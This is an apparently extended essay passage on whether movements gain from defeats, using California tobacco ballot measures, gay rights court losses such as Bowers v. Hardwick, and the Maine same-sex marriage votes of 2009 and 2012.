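Proposition 99 raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside a fifth of the money for anti-smoking education. Its connection to the earlier defeats is weak. The idea came from Gerald Meral, who ran an environmental group and wanted a five-cent tax for environmental programs. The American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society took up the idea and made the tax larger.

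The people who had lost in 1978 and 1980 refused to join the coalition. Hanauer said he had been "snake bitten twice" and did not want a third try. Glantz told the campaign director that the measure had no chance, and that the money would be wasted even if it passed. Their organization, by now called Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (ANR), was also busy with local laws, which were passing steadily. The coalition had also offended them by asking ANR for $25,000 for a seat on the executive committee when ANR's whole budget was under $200,000. Still, the veterans badly misjudged the odds, partly because of their defeats. The case for losing forward assumes that experienced people will use their experience in the next campaign, but these people had learned from two losses to avoid the kind of campaign that then succeeded.

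The new campaign did inherit some resources and experience. ANR lent it a mailing list and gave it access to a network of volunteers, and Ken Masterton, who had managed the Proposition P campaign, coordinated the signature drive. But paid workers gathered 73 percent of the signatures. The health charities had expected their own volunteers to collect most of them, as GASP's volunteers had done ten years earlier, but found that people who had signed up for charity work were uncomfortable with politics.

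The campaign also had a source of money that the earlier ones lacked. Those measures had offered potential backers no revenue, but the new tax would raise about $600 million a year. The coalition gave medical services a larger share of it in return for help with the petition, and medical groups, chiefly hospitals, supplied about 40 percent of the campaign's contributions. After the vote, some of these allies, including the state medical association, pressed for money to be moved from anti-smoking education into medical services, and by 1994 the legislature had moved $190 million.

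The tobacco industry spent $21.4 million, and the measure's supporters spent $1.6 million. The industry's most effective advertisement showed an undercover policeman predicting a wave of cigarette smuggling and crime, and support fell from 72 percent in August to 58 percent in September. Then the state's attorney general dismissed the claim. The director of the supporters' campaign heard at a party that the policeman had also acted in films, and found one in which he played a murderer. The director sent a clip to television stations, and the industry dropped the advertisement. The measure passed with 58 percent of the vote.

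The industry lost in 1988 despite outspending supporters by thirteen to one, after winning in 1980 with an advantage of about four to one. Money alone cannot explain the difference. Voters had come to distrust the companies, the 1988 measure taxed a product that a minority used, and its backers made a lucky find in the final weeks.

### What the industry learned

The tobacco industry kept its experts from one campaign to the next. Tarrance polled for it on Propositions 5, 10 and P and on the tobacco tax. The agency that ran the 1978 campaign made the advertisements for the 1980 one, and the firm that managed the 1980 campaign also managed the one in San Francisco. Experience made them faster and sometimes more careful. An independent pollster thought the size of the industry's spending had begun to lose it votes in 1978. In 1980 the industry spent less and held back most of its advertising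 until the last weeks.

But this opposition predated the two ballot campaigns. According to Glantz and Balbach, Minnesota's 1975 clean air law had already alarmed the industry, which began planning against Proposition 5 before anyone had written the measure. Counter-mobilization does little harm when the opponents are already rich, organized and fully alert, but it does more when a campaign alerts an industry that had not been paying attention. This limits how far the case applies elsewhere.

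The industry changed its strategy more after it began losing. It could beat a bill in the state capitol, but it could not send enough people to every city council. It turned to preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Preemption later appeared in the fight over state AI laws as well. By December 1990 six states had preempted some kind of local tobacco law. In January 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's political arm, made a "reasonable" statewide smoking law with preemption one of its long-term aims in California.

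The tobacco industry's first attempt to preempt local smoking laws through the state legislature, in 1991, collapsed when someone leaked a memo recording Assembly Speaker Willie Brown's advice to make the bill look like comprehensive regulation. Another bill, AB 996, passed the assembly in 1993 but died in the senate. In 1994 Philip Morris put much the same proposal on the ballot as Proposition 188, which its campaign presented as a strict smoking law. The measure would have overturned 85 local laws on smoke-free workplaces and 96 on smoke-free restaurants. Voters rejected it. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (ANR) helped by getting federal regulators to make Philip Morris disclose its sponsorship in the advertisements, as Loveday's lawyers had tried to do in San Francisco eleven years earlier. By 1996 the industry was promoting preemption in more than twenty states, according to ANR's timeline,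 *Pivotal Events in Smokefree Movement History*.

In July 1994 the governor signed AB 13, a statewide law that made most indoor workplaces smoke-free from January 1995 and bars from 1998. It was far stricter than Propositions 5 and 10, which would have required only separate sections in restaurants. The local laws did much to bring it about. By 1993 they guaranteed smoke-free workplaces to nearly two-thirds of the state's workers, and the restaurant owners' association backed a state law because it wanted one rule for everyone.

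ANR had begun with two attempts at a state law, but it opposed this bill, as did Glantz. The restaurant owners had insisted on preemption, and ANR feared that the industry would get the legislature to weaken the bill's smoking rules while keeping its ban on local ones. ANR's years of local work had given it good reasons to distrust the legislature, but that work also made it too pessimistic about this bill. The bill passed and its smoking rules stayed in place, and in 1998 an appeals court ruled that cities could still regulate smoking.

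### Propositions 29 and 56

A second pair of votes seems to fit the losing-forward pattern better. Proposition 29, which would have raised the cigarette tax by $1 a pack to fund medical research and tobacco control, lost in June 2012 by 50.2 percent to 49.8. Four years later, voters approved Proposition 56, a $2 increase, with about 64 percent of the vote.

Cox, Barry and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco Control in California, 2007-2014*, studied the first vote before the result of the second was known. Glantz was again a co-author. The industry and its allies had spent $47.7 million against the supporters' $8.4 million. The researchers thought the result was too close to have a single explanation, but they partly blamed soft advertising that failed to confront the industry. Activists had learned to confront it in San Francisco in 1983, in a fight the American Cancer Society supported. The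 Society led the 2012 campaign and should have known the lesson. Know-how can be lost when different people run the next campaign.

Cox and colleagues correctly concluded that a future tax measure could win. They also advised making tobacco control the clear top priority for spending, so that the measure would be easier to defend. Proposition 56 instead sent most of its revenue to Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for people with low incomes. That brought in doctors, hospitals and a health workers' union as major backers, much as the promise of money for hospitals had in 1988, and supporters raised several times what they had in 2012. Proposition 56 was on the ballot in a presidential election, which drew far more voters than the low-turnout primary in which Proposition 29 lost. The new measure also taxed electronic cigarettes, which had become a public worry since the first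 vote.

Any of these changes could have moved the result by more than the half point supporters needed. The narrow defeat probably increased their political capacity by showing donors that a win was close. But it can hardly have created the ability to run such a campaign, because Californians had already raised the tobacco tax by ballot in 1988 and 1998.

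## Case history: gay rights groups after defeats in court

When Californians voted down the first smoking measure, its sponsors corrected the faults and put a new one on the ballot two years later. A lost court case can be harder to recover from because it can set a precedent. Once a high court rejects a legal argument, lower courts must reject it in later cases, and the high court usually stands by its own rulings. *Litigation Strategies Again* (2016), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, describes the fear that a loss will become entrenched and damage later, stronger cases, since the Supreme Court can take a long time to revisit even a terrible decision.

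A movement also has less control over who goes to court. A ballot measure needs thousands of signatures and a bill needs a sponsor, but anyone with a grievance can sue. One person's lawsuit can bind a whole group, as the law professor Douglas NeJaime noted in *The Legal Mobilization Dilemma* (2012).

### Baker, Bowers and Hernandez

In 1970 Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage license in Minnesota. The clerk refused, the state supreme court sided with the clerk, and in October 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed the couple's appeal in one sentence, for lack of "a substantial federal question". The justices heard no argument and gave no further explanation, but such a dismissal counts as a ruling on the merits. Lawyers defending marriage bans cited the case, *Baker v. Nelson*, for the next four decades. In 2014 a federal appeals court relied partly on it to uphold four states'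 bans, and the Supreme Court did not overrule *Baker* until 2015.

*Bowers v. Hardwick* did wider damage. Police in Atlanta had arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom for having sex with another man, and he challenged Georgia's law against sodomy. In June 1986 the Supreme Court upheld the law five to four. *Before Losing* (NeJaime, 2025) describes how judges then used the ruling in cases that had nothing to do with sodomy charges. A year later a federal appeals court reasoned that it could hardly call official discrimination against gay people unconstitutional if states could make sodomy a crime.

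The lawyers who brought *Bowers*, however, had a real chance of ending every sodomy law in the country. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote against them, later said he had probably made a mistake. The decision to sue may therefore have been reasonable, even if the loss did more harm than good.

The third defeat did less lasting harm. In July 2006, in *Hernandez v. Robles*, New York's highest court held that the state constitution did not require the state to let same-sex couples marry. The ruling did not have to be overturned before they could marry, because it left the question to the legislature. The state senate rejected a marriage bill in December 2009 by 38 votes to 24, then passed one in June 2011 by 33 to 29, after an election and with the support of a new governor, Andrew Cuomo. This sequence does not show that the court defeat helped. The legislature could have passed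 the same bill if nobody had sued, and a win in 2006 would have let same-sex couples marry in New York five years earlier.

### Winning Through Losing

NeJaime's best-known article, *Winning Through Losing* (2011), is about what lawyers do after a defeat. Scholars had argued for years over whether court victories change society, but most assumed that losing was simply bad for a movement. NeJaime thought advocates could sometimes use a loss to their advantage, and he divided the possible benefits into two kinds.

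A loss can affect a movement internally by making people more aware of their position, strengthening their resolve, bringing in donations and giving an organization a clearer identity. It can also help advocates externally, with people outside the movement. They can tell legislators and other officials that the courts have failed and that they must act instead, or urge voters to overrule judges who are out of step with the public. A loss may also lead opponents to relax.

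NeJaime's main example is the response to *Bowers*. Advocates used anger at the ruling to raise money and recruit, and he counts at least 21 state groups formed between 1986 and 2003. The groups persuaded some legislatures to repeal sodomy laws. Lawyers also turned to state courts, which can find stronger rights in a state constitution than the Supreme Court finds in the federal one. Eleven states decriminalized sodomy in those years, eight of them through their courts. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) the Supreme Court overruled *Bowers*, and the majority pointed out that only thirteen states still had such laws.

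The ACLU and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law group, challenged Montana's sodomy law, and the Montana Supreme Court struck it down because the state constitution expressly protects privacy. The US Supreme Court could not review the decision because it was based on state law. NeJaime reports that the ruling became an important precedent for a second case, in which the two groups won health insurance for the same-sex partners of state university employees.

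Other movements have used court losses in similar ways. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected Lilly Ledbetter's equal pay claim, and in 2009 a newly Democratic government responded with a law named after her, the first bill President Obama signed. After California's supreme court ruled for same-sex couples in 2008, conservative Christian groups persuaded voters to reverse the decision with Proposition 8.

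NeJaime has since complained that some readers took him to argue that lawsuits help a movement whether they win or lose. One scholar cited his article as showing that litigation is "always good for social movements". NeJaime had claimed only that a loss may help. The lawyers he studied often avoided going to court, and they could use a defeat because they were already working with lobbyists and public educators.

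### Bowers or AIDS?

NeJaime's count of new groups starts in 1986, so it cannot show whether they formed faster after *Bowers* than before. AIDS is the obvious rival explanation for the new groups. Doctors reported the first American cases in 1981, and volunteers in New York founded Gay Men's Health Crisis the next year. ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group, began in March 1987, nine months after *Bowers*. The epidemic would have given gay people urgent reasons to organize, donate and lobby state governments even if the Supreme Court had never heard Hardwick's case.

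Some of the anger was plainly about the ruling. In October 1987, two days after a national march for gay rights in Washington, police arrested hundreds of people protesting *Bowers* at the Supreme Court. But many of the protesters were also angry about AIDS, and the two causes probably reinforced each other.

Comparing states would help separate the effect of *Bowers* from that of AIDS. *Bowers* mattered most where sodomy was still a crime, but AIDS also hit hard in New York and California, which had dropped their sodomy laws before 1986. If the ruling drove the growth, new groups should have appeared soon after it and mainly in states that still had such laws. A single total for seventeen years cannot show when or where the groups appeared.

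The pace of decriminalization also does not show whether the defeat in *Bowers* helped or hurt. Every state outlawed sodomy until 1961, and 26 had stopped by the time of *Bowers*, about one a year. Eleven more followed in the next seventeen years, about two every three years. This slowdown does not prove that the defeat did harm, because the remaining states were probably harder to win. But the eleven states cannot simply count as gains from losing, since more states would probably have followed anyway.

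There is better evidence that the defeat changed the movement's methods than that it increased membership. Before 1986, most of the states that decriminalized sodomy did so when legislators rewrote their criminal codes. After *Bowers* closed the federal courts to the privacy claim against sodomy laws, most of the change came through state courts. This was strategic adaptation, much like the California smoking campaigners' move to city councils.

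The losses also made movement lawyers more cautious. Gwendolyn Leachman, a legal scholar whose research NeJaime cites, found that they feared losing a marriage case would hurt cases on parenting and domestic partnership, because courts had used earlier losses against them in other cases. For years they brought marriage claims only in state courts and under state constitutions. *Hernandez* was one of those cases, so the loss was binding only in New York. Lawyers at private firms had not learned the same caution. One told Leachman that everyone on the team had expected to win and that probably no one had thought deeply about what a loss would mean.

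### Suing in the expectation of losing

The lawyers NeJaime describes hoped to win and made the best of defeat. Ben Depoorter, also a law professor, considers groups that sue knowing they will probably lose in *The Upside of Losing* (2013). In the standard economic model, a plaintiff weighs the chance of winning and the likely award against the cost of the lawsuit. Depoorter adds that a group with a cause should also weigh the political gain from a defeat against the harm from a bad precedent. In the model set out earlier, the political gain counts toward g and the harm from the precedent toward h. The precedent may also lower s, the chance of a timely second attempt, if no court will reconsider the question for decades.

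His main example is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). A Connecticut city wanted to take private homes for a redevelopment plan, and several owners refused to sell. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented them and lost in the Supreme Court. The public was furious. Within five years 43 states had changed their laws to limit such takings, and seven of them had amended their constitutions.

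Depoorter thinks a defeat in court can win more support than a report or a protest. It gives the public a sympathetic victim and makes people take sides. It can also direct their anger at someone able to change the law. The *Kelo* majority said that states could set tighter limits on eminent domain, so voters knew whom to press. A movement may therefore benefit from losing in a court that defers to legislators.

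The precedent also did little harm, because earlier decisions already allowed cities to take property for such purposes. Depoorter advises groups to look for cases like this, where the law is already against them and a loss can hardly make it worse. *Bowers* was not such a case, because the Court had never fully considered whether the right to privacy covered gay sex. The loss set a clear and damaging precedent that it did not.

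Even *Kelo* may be a weaker success than the 43 states suggest. Depoorter notes legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that many of the new laws were symbolic and gave owners little protection. He also concedes that if another strategy could have won a better ruling, the lawsuit was partly a missed opportunity. He admits that the world might look much the same without the copyright case that inspired a movement for free culture.

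A case that serves the movement may harm the client. A defendant who fears publicity can offer a generous settlement, often on condition that the terms stay secret. Taking the money helps the client but leaves the movement without a precedent or a public defeat, so the group behind the case may have to persuade the client to refuse. Susette Kelo, the lead plaintiff in the eminent domain case Kelo v. City of New London, lost but eventually got more than $400,000, and her house was moved to another part of the city. Other clients who turn down a settlement and lose may get nothing.

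If clients do settle, their settlements can harm the law in another way. Catherine Albiston, who studied rulings on the right to family and medical leave, argues in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) that people who succeed early often leave no ruling for later judges to use. Large employers can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. Because early rulings shape later ones, individual successes can leave the next plaintiff with mostly unfavorable precedents.

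### Success Without Victory

Jules Lobel, whose book on lost cases appears in the first section, has a lower standard for success than NeJaime or Depoorter. He thinks a case can succeed by keeping an injustice in public view, whatever the court decides. In his interview with Democracy Now!, he described Susan B. Anthony, who persuaded election inspectors in Rochester, New York, to let her vote in 1872. The government prosecuted her, and the judge did not let the jury decide the verdict. She lost, but she used the case to argue for women's suffrage before hundreds of thousands of people.

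But Anthony's legal argument, that the Fourteenth Amendment already gave women the vote, did badly. Another suffragist took the same claim to the Supreme Court, which unanimously rejected it in 1875. Women then had to win the vote state by state and by constitutional amendment, which took until 1920. Anthony's trial may have helped to recruit the people who did that work, but the legal strategy behind it also led to a ruling that ended the quickest way to win the vote.

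Lobel also cites the steelworkers of Youngstown, Ohio, who sued U.S. Steel over plant closings. They lost, and the city stopped making steel, but he credits them with inspiring other fights against closings. He gives no example of a closing that those later fights prevented. In 2003 he said of a pending case on the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay that his side would have achieved its purposes whether it won or lost. Almost no case can fail if publicity alone counts as success. When the Supreme Court ruled for the prisoners the next year, they gained the right to challenge their detention in court, which publicity could not have given them.

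Some of these benefits may come from going to court rather than from losing there. Briker, in *The Anatomy of Social Movement Litigation*, argues that certain parts of the legal process give activists opportunities beyond the legal case, within limits set by procedural rules. Anthony could talk about her trial before the verdict, and an acquittal might have helped her just as much. In such cases the publicity is a reason to sue, but the defeat contributes little.

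### Doubts about courts

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, argues in *The Hollow Hope* that American courts can almost never produce significant social reform. Judges depend on others to enforce their rulings, and a victory may leave supporters satisfied with a right that exists only on paper. The Judicial Power Project, a British group critical of judicial power, published an essay that makes a broader claim, that progressive change can come only from legislation and social movements. The eight state courts that struck down sodomy laws are evidence against that claim.

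Depoorter replies that much of this criticism applies only to victories. A defeat doesn't make supporters complacent, and it may push them into the organizing and lobbying that critics of litigation prefer. This answers the point about complacency, but Rosenberg also doubts that lawsuits do much to mobilize supporters, change public opinion or move legislators. If he is right, defeats will usually go unnoticed too. *Kelo* shows that a ruling can cause an outcry, but Depoorter chose the case because of that outcry.

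Albiston raised different objections in *The Dark Side of Litigation as a Social Movement Strategy*, her 2011 reply to NeJaime. She observed that his argument relies on words such as "may" and "might", and that a court loss can make a cause look illegitimate, especially when the group is already unpopular. Advocates will call the ruling unjust, but they cannot control how others see it. She expected losses to be most useful under divided government, when a legislature may correct a court's ruling. When one party controls the government, a loss can entrench the policy for years.

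*Before Losing* largely accepts these points and applies them to *United States v. Skrmetti*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for gender dysphoria in minors. The ACLU had brought the case, and by the time of the ruling most observers expected it to lose. Republicans, who controlled Tennessee's government, Congress and the presidency, welcomed the decision. A federal appeals court soon relied on it to let a Georgia county exclude sex-change surgery from its employees' health insurance. In NeJaime's view, the ruling also weakened the law on sex discrimination, which harmed women's groups that had not chosen the case.

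Chase Strangio, the ACLU's lead lawyer, said the fight itself was empowering and that the other side had forced it on them. NeJaime does not say whether the ACLU was wrong to sue. Other lawyers might have brought a similar case, perhaps with less skill. But NeJaime thinks advocates can limit a likely loss by suing in state court, making a narrower claim or not appealing. *Controlling Our Losses*, a post on another legal blog, Take Care, extends the advice to legislators. It criticizes a California law requiring companies to put women on their boards, because the Supreme Court could use the law to create lasting obstacles to other progressive laws.

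NeJaime saw in 2011 that marriage campaigners might not be able to repeat the recovery from *Bowers*. After that ruling, campaigners could still turn to state judges and legislators, but many states had since written marriage bans into their constitutions, which neither judges nor legislators could override on state-law grounds. If the Supreme Court had upheld those bans, campaigners would have had to ask voters to repeal them, and voters had usually sided with their opponents. He thought a loss over the federal Defense of Marriage Act would be easier to recover from, because Congress could still repeal the act.

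## Case history: marriage equality after defeats at the ballot

Voters passed most of the marriage bans that worried NeJaime. Between 1998 and 2009, supporters of same-sex marriage lost about thirty statewide votes. In November 2012 they won four on one day, and in June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry in every state. Maine voted on the question in both 2009 and 2012, which allows a closer before-and-after comparison than the smoking campaigns or the sodomy cases do.

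### About thirty defeats

The losses began after a court victory in Hawaii. In 1991 three couples sued the state for the right to marry. According to Harvard Law School's *How Same-Sex Marriage Came to Be*, no national gay rights organization would back the case because it looked hopeless. But in 1993 the state supreme court ruled the marriage law presumptively unconstitutional and sent the case back for trial. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In 1998, before any couple had married under the ruling, Hawaii's voters approved a constitutional amendment that let the legislature limit marriage to a man and a woman.

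Much the same happened on a larger scale after November 2003, when the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex couples. Hunter (2017), in *Varieties of Constitutional Experience*, counts thirteen states that put bans in their constitutions in 2004, eleven of them on election day. Movement leaders thought they had a plausible chance of winning only in Oregon, and they lost there too.

| Vote | Against same-sex marriage | For |
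|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1998 | 69% | 31% |
| Oregon, 2004 (the closest that year) | 57% | 43% |
| Mississippi, 2004 (the widest margin that year) | 86% | 14% |
| California, Proposition 8, 2008 | 52% | 48% |
| Maine, repeal of the marriage law, 2009 | 53% | 47% |
| Maine, 2012 | 47% | 53% |
| Maryland, 2012 | 48% | 52% |
| Washington, 2012 | 46% | 54% |
| Minnesota, proposed ban, 2012 | 48% | 52% |

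Brookings' *Breakthrough! Gay Marriage Is Now Mainstream* (2012) called the ballot losses on same-sex marriage "the most perfect record of failure in modern American politics." That is nearly right, but it overlooks Arizona, where voters rejected a broad ban in 2006 before approving a narrower one in 2008.

Opponents of same-sex marriage forced most of these votes, so the movement had rarely chosen to risk a loss, but it still had to decide how to campaign when it expected to lose. Hunter describes a debate over strategy that dated from the 1970s. Some advocates wanted to focus entirely on winning the current election, with polls, professional staff and a turnout operation. Others wanted to use a losing campaign to build lasting coalitions and make voters more comfortable with gay couples. Maine's 2009 campaign took the first approach.

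### What the 2009 campaign left in Maine

In spring 2009, Maine's legislature passed a same-sex marriage law and the governor signed it. Before the law could take effect, opponents collected signatures for a repeal vote. Supporters spent $5 million to opponents' $2.5 million (Bangor Daily News, *Gay marriage supporters announce campaign name, manager*, 2012) and lost by 33,000 votes.

Jasmine Beach-Ferrara, who ran a national group that organized for gay rights, volunteered in the campaign and reviewed it afterward. Canvassers asked people how they planned to vote, rated them from one to five and moved on. By early fall the campaign had identified as many supporters as it thought it needed. It then stopped calling on undecided voters and concentrated on getting its supporters to the polls. In the town of Biddeford, Beach-Ferrara met a couple who had raised a gay grandson. Both opposed same-sex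 marriage, but after a long conversation the wife said she was still making up her mind. The campaign had no plans to send a canvasser back, and both voted for repeal.

The campaign left a list of supporters, though not one long enough to win, and volunteers who were tired of reading from scripts. The ACLU of Maine published an account by a man who had volunteered more than 100 hours in 2009 and learned afterward that a close relative, whom he had never thought to ask, had voted against marriage equality. A half-hour conversation was enough to explain why marriage mattered to him.

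Other parts of the 2012 campaign owed less to the defeat. According to GLAD, a New England gay rights law group, the coalition had begun its public education work six years before the win, so the work started before the 2009 loss and continued after it. Matt McTighe, who managed the 2012 campaign, had spent the two years since the loss running GLAD's public education in Maine. He had learned his job before that, as political director of the successful campaign to protect same-sex marriage in Massachusetts.

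### From rights to commitment

The movement studied its losses more thoroughly than the California smoking campaigners had. David Fleischer, an organizer at the Los Angeles Gay and Lesbian Center, wrote a 448-page review of Proposition 8. Keen News Service's *Prop 8 loss* (2010) reports the review's main finding that about 500,000 voters, most of the 600,000-vote winning margin, had been ready to oppose the ban until the last six weeks. Then advertisements about what children would learn in school frightened parents, and the campaign against the ban did little to reassure them.

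Fleischer also found that the defeat was worse than it looked. In *Behind the numbers of Prop. 8*, he explained that voters were confused because a "no" vote was a vote for same-sex marriage. Polls suggested that half a million opponents of same-sex marriage had voted no by mistake. He estimated that the real division was 54 to 46 against same-sex marriage, which left supporters a million votes short of reversing the result.

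Third Way, a centrist think tank, polled 602 Maine voters in the week after the 2009 vote. In *Moving the Middle on Marriage*, Erickson and Kessler (2010) focused on the 47 percent who favored some legal recognition for gay couples but not marriage. Nearly four in five of this group had voted for repeal. The campaign had told them that separate is not equal, but only 32 percent agreed. They thought of marriage more as a lifelong commitment than as a set of rights. Fifty-five percent believed gay couples wanted to change marriage, while 34 percent thought they wanted to join it.

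Focus groups in Oregon gave similar results. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Funding Research for Advocacy*, an account from the movement's side, explains why campaigners kept using the language of rights for so long. Their advertisements, such as one in 2006 about a man kept from his partner's hospital room, did well in polls. Viewers agreed that the treatment was unfair but still voted against same-sex marriage. By 2012, the best-known advertisement in Maine showed four generations of one family at a kitchen table. The grandparents talked about their 59 years of marriage and said they wanted the same for their granddaughter and her partner.

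But the movement had been advised to use this message before most of its thirty defeats. Hunter reports that the ACLU commissioned ten focus groups in 2003, and the researchers' top recommendation was to talk about commitment. A reader's comment on the Stanford Social Innovation Review article adds that the Massachusetts campaign used a love-and-commitment advertisement in 2007, a year before Proposition 8. The later defeats led the movement to follow the advice six years after receiving it. They may have been necessary, since campaigners had little reason to drop advertisements that polled well.

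### Canvassing after Proposition 8

The new canvassing method is more plausibly a product of defeat. Freedom to Marry's *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations*, the national campaign's own record, traces it to Los Angeles, where activists went back to voters three months after Proposition 8 passed and asked how they had voted and why. In the first year, they and a statewide group held 40,000 of these conversations.

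Organizers in Maine adapted the method. Canvassers asked voters to rate their support for same-sex marriage, then asked why they chose that rating, what their own marriages meant to them, and whether they knew anyone gay. Canvassers were supposed to listen for two-thirds of the time. Conversations averaged seven minutes at the door and five by phone, and a volunteer reached only about two undecided voters per shift. Between March 2011 and November 2012, the campaign held 172,096 conversations with about 125,000 people. Volunteers handled a little over a third of the conversations, and paid staff handled the rest.

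Freedom to Marry says that a test before the launch raised support on an index by "as much as 12.2%", presumably the best of several results. Talking Points Memo reported that about 22 percent of the people contacted changed their minds. If canvassers recorded those changes at the end of the conversation, some would not have lasted, as the woman in Biddeford showed. Supporters won in 2012 by about 37,000 votes, so the conversations decided the result only if they permanently changed the votes of about one in seven people reached.

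In December 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in the journal *Science* that one short conversation could change a voter's view of same-sex marriage for months, which seemed to prove that the Los Angeles method worked. Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat the study and found problems with it. LaCour admitted falsifying some details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), and *Science* retracted the article in May 2015.

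The next year Broockman and Kalla, in *Durably reducing transphobia*, reported a real trial in Miami with the same Los Angeles organization. It tested conversations about prejudice against transgender people, whom a new county law protected from discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,825 voters through what looked like an unrelated survey and randomly assigned half to a ten-minute conversation about prejudice and half to one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of the 1,825 at home, and the researchers sent these people more surveys over three months.

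People in the first group felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the difference was still there after three months. By comparison, Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect on support for the law was less clear. Broockman and Kalla found no effect in the first two surveys. After they added a definition of "transgender" to the question, the first group was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale, and 0.30 points more supportive after three months.

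In 2020 the same researchers published three larger trials, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. Conversations that included an exchange of personal stories changed attitudes for at least four months, while arguments alone had no effect. But the changes were small, at most 0.08 of a standard deviation. The trials show that the method works, though on subjects that most voters had thought about less than marriage, and they give little reason to believe that one in seven people in Maine changed their vote.

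### Maine and the national trend

Support for same-sex marriage was rising across the country. Third Way's *The State of Relationship Recognition in 2013* describes an analysis of 98 national surveys in which support rose 16 points between 2004 and 2011, or about 2.3 points a year. In Pew's polls, support rose from 42 percent in 2010 to 55 percent in 2015, or 2.6 points a year. At those rates, support should have grown by seven or eight points between the two Maine votes, but the vote in favor grew by 5.5 points.

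The comparison gives no sign that support grew faster in Maine than nationally, though polls and votes measure different things and opinion may move more slowly in a state where support is already high. Freedom to Marry reports that support in the state rose 4 percent between the start of the canvassing and the first television advertisements in June 2012. At the national rate, it would have risen about three points in those fifteen months.

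The results in the other winning states also make it hard to credit Maine's win to its earlier defeat. Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage by almost the same margins as Maine, though neither had previously lost a statewide vote on it. MinnPost (2012) reports that the campaigns in Minnesota, Maine and Washington all relied on the new message research, and that Maryland adapted it. The lessons of defeats elsewhere had spread through the national groups by 2012, so states could benefit from them without having lost a vote themselves.

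Turnout may explain much of the change in Maine. The 2009 vote fell in an off year, and the 2012 vote drew 136,000 more people because it shared the ballot with a presidential election. If everyone who voted in 2009 had returned and voted the same way, same-sex marriage would still have passed with support from 62 percent of the additional voters, which is believable for a group that was probably younger. Matching the actual margin would have required 76 percent, so some people very likely changed their minds.

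Generational change is too slow to be the main cause of the 16-point rise in national support between 2004 and 2011. If an eighth of adults in 2011 had come of age since 2004, and they were 40 points more favorable than the people they replaced, that would account for only 5 points of the rise. Support also rose by 21 points among moderates and 8 among evangelical Protestants. Money explains little in Maine, where supporters outspent their opponents two to one in 2009 and lost.

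Support for same-sex marriage had been rising for years while the campaigners were still using the message they later abandoned. This weakens their best reply, that they helped cause the national trend. WGBH's *How Gay Marriage Won* (2021) reports that Sasha Issenberg, a journalist who wrote a history of the campaign, points to polls in which the most common reason people gave for changing their minds was knowing someone gay. The canvassers in Maine were trying to make people think about those friends and relatives. They probably sped up a change that was already under way, but neither Maine's results nor the later trials suggest that they sped it up by much.

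After the 2009 vote, the statistician Nate Silver suggested that campaigns might not matter very much on this issue because people feel strongly about it and are seldom open to persuasion. Beach-Ferrara, who quotes him, disagreed. She had seen people change their views when a friend or relative came out, though she did not expect a single scripted visit from a stranger to have that effect.

### The cost of the amendments

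By 2012 thirty states had banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions, not counting Hawaii, whose amendment left the decision to legislators. NeJaime had pointed out that, without a federal ruling, only another statewide vote could remove a ban. Nevada's voters were the first to repeal one, in 2020, five years after *Obergefell* made the bans unenforceable.

None of the four wins in 2012 overturned a constitutional amendment. Maine's voters had repealed an ordinary law in 2009, so supporters needed only to pass another one. Maine is therefore a poor guide to the other defeats, most of which left supporters unable to win just by passing a law.

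Couples in Maine waited three years after the repeal vote. In California they waited more than four, until a federal court ruling against Proposition 8 took effect in 2013. In most of the thirteen states that adopted amendments in 2004, they waited until *Obergefell*, more than ten years later. Much of that delay would have happened without the amendments. Mississippi's legislature, for example, was never going to pass a marriage law. The amendment may have made more difference in Oregon. Neighboring Washington had no amendment and let same-sex couples marry from December 2012, while couples in Oregon needed a federal court ruling and waited until May 2014. If Oregon would otherwise have followed Washington, the amendment delayed their marriages by about a year and a half.

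Hunter argues that the movement gave up much of its earlier case for protecting other kinds of families when its new message presented gay couples as just like other married couples. The legal victory may be of little use to people who want recognition without marriage.

### Whether the first cases came too soon

Many advocates thought the early lawsuits were a mistake. Before 2004, some movement leaders wanted to work on job discrimination first because they believed the country was not ready to discuss marriage. The legal historian Michael Klarman, whom Hunter quotes, blames the 2004 backlash more on the weddings that San Francisco officials performed early that year than on the Massachusetts ruling that inspired them. Either way, the opposition was reacting to the movement's successes. Hawaii's amendment also followed a win in court. Any early campaign that gets attention provokes counter-mobilization,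 even if it wins.

A counterargument is that opponents were already looking for a fight. Hunter notes that conservative groups turned to marriage after the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado amendment against gay rights laws in 1996. They might have found the issue without the Hawaii court ruling, but that ruling made it much easier to use because it seemed about to legalize same-sex marriage. The early cases also led to same-sex marriages in Massachusetts from 2004, and the man who later ran the Maine campaign got his training in the fight to keep them legal.

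In May 2005, ten leaders of gay rights groups met at an airport hotel in Jersey City to agree on a slower plan. They wanted ten states with same-sex marriage, ten with civil unions, ten with lesser protections, and better public opinion in the other twenty. They expected this to take until 2020 or 2025, and thought it would be safe to ask the Supreme Court for a national ruling only after that. The Court issued one in 2015. Having just lost thirteen states in a year, they had been too pessimistic, as the veterans of the smoking campaigns had been in 1988.

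In 2009 two well-known lawyers, Theodore Olson and David Boies, challenged Proposition 8 in federal court. The main gay rights groups wanted them to wait because they feared another defeat like *Bowers*. In 2013 the Supreme Court ended the case on a procedural ground, which restored same-sex marriage in California but did not decide whether other states had to allow it.

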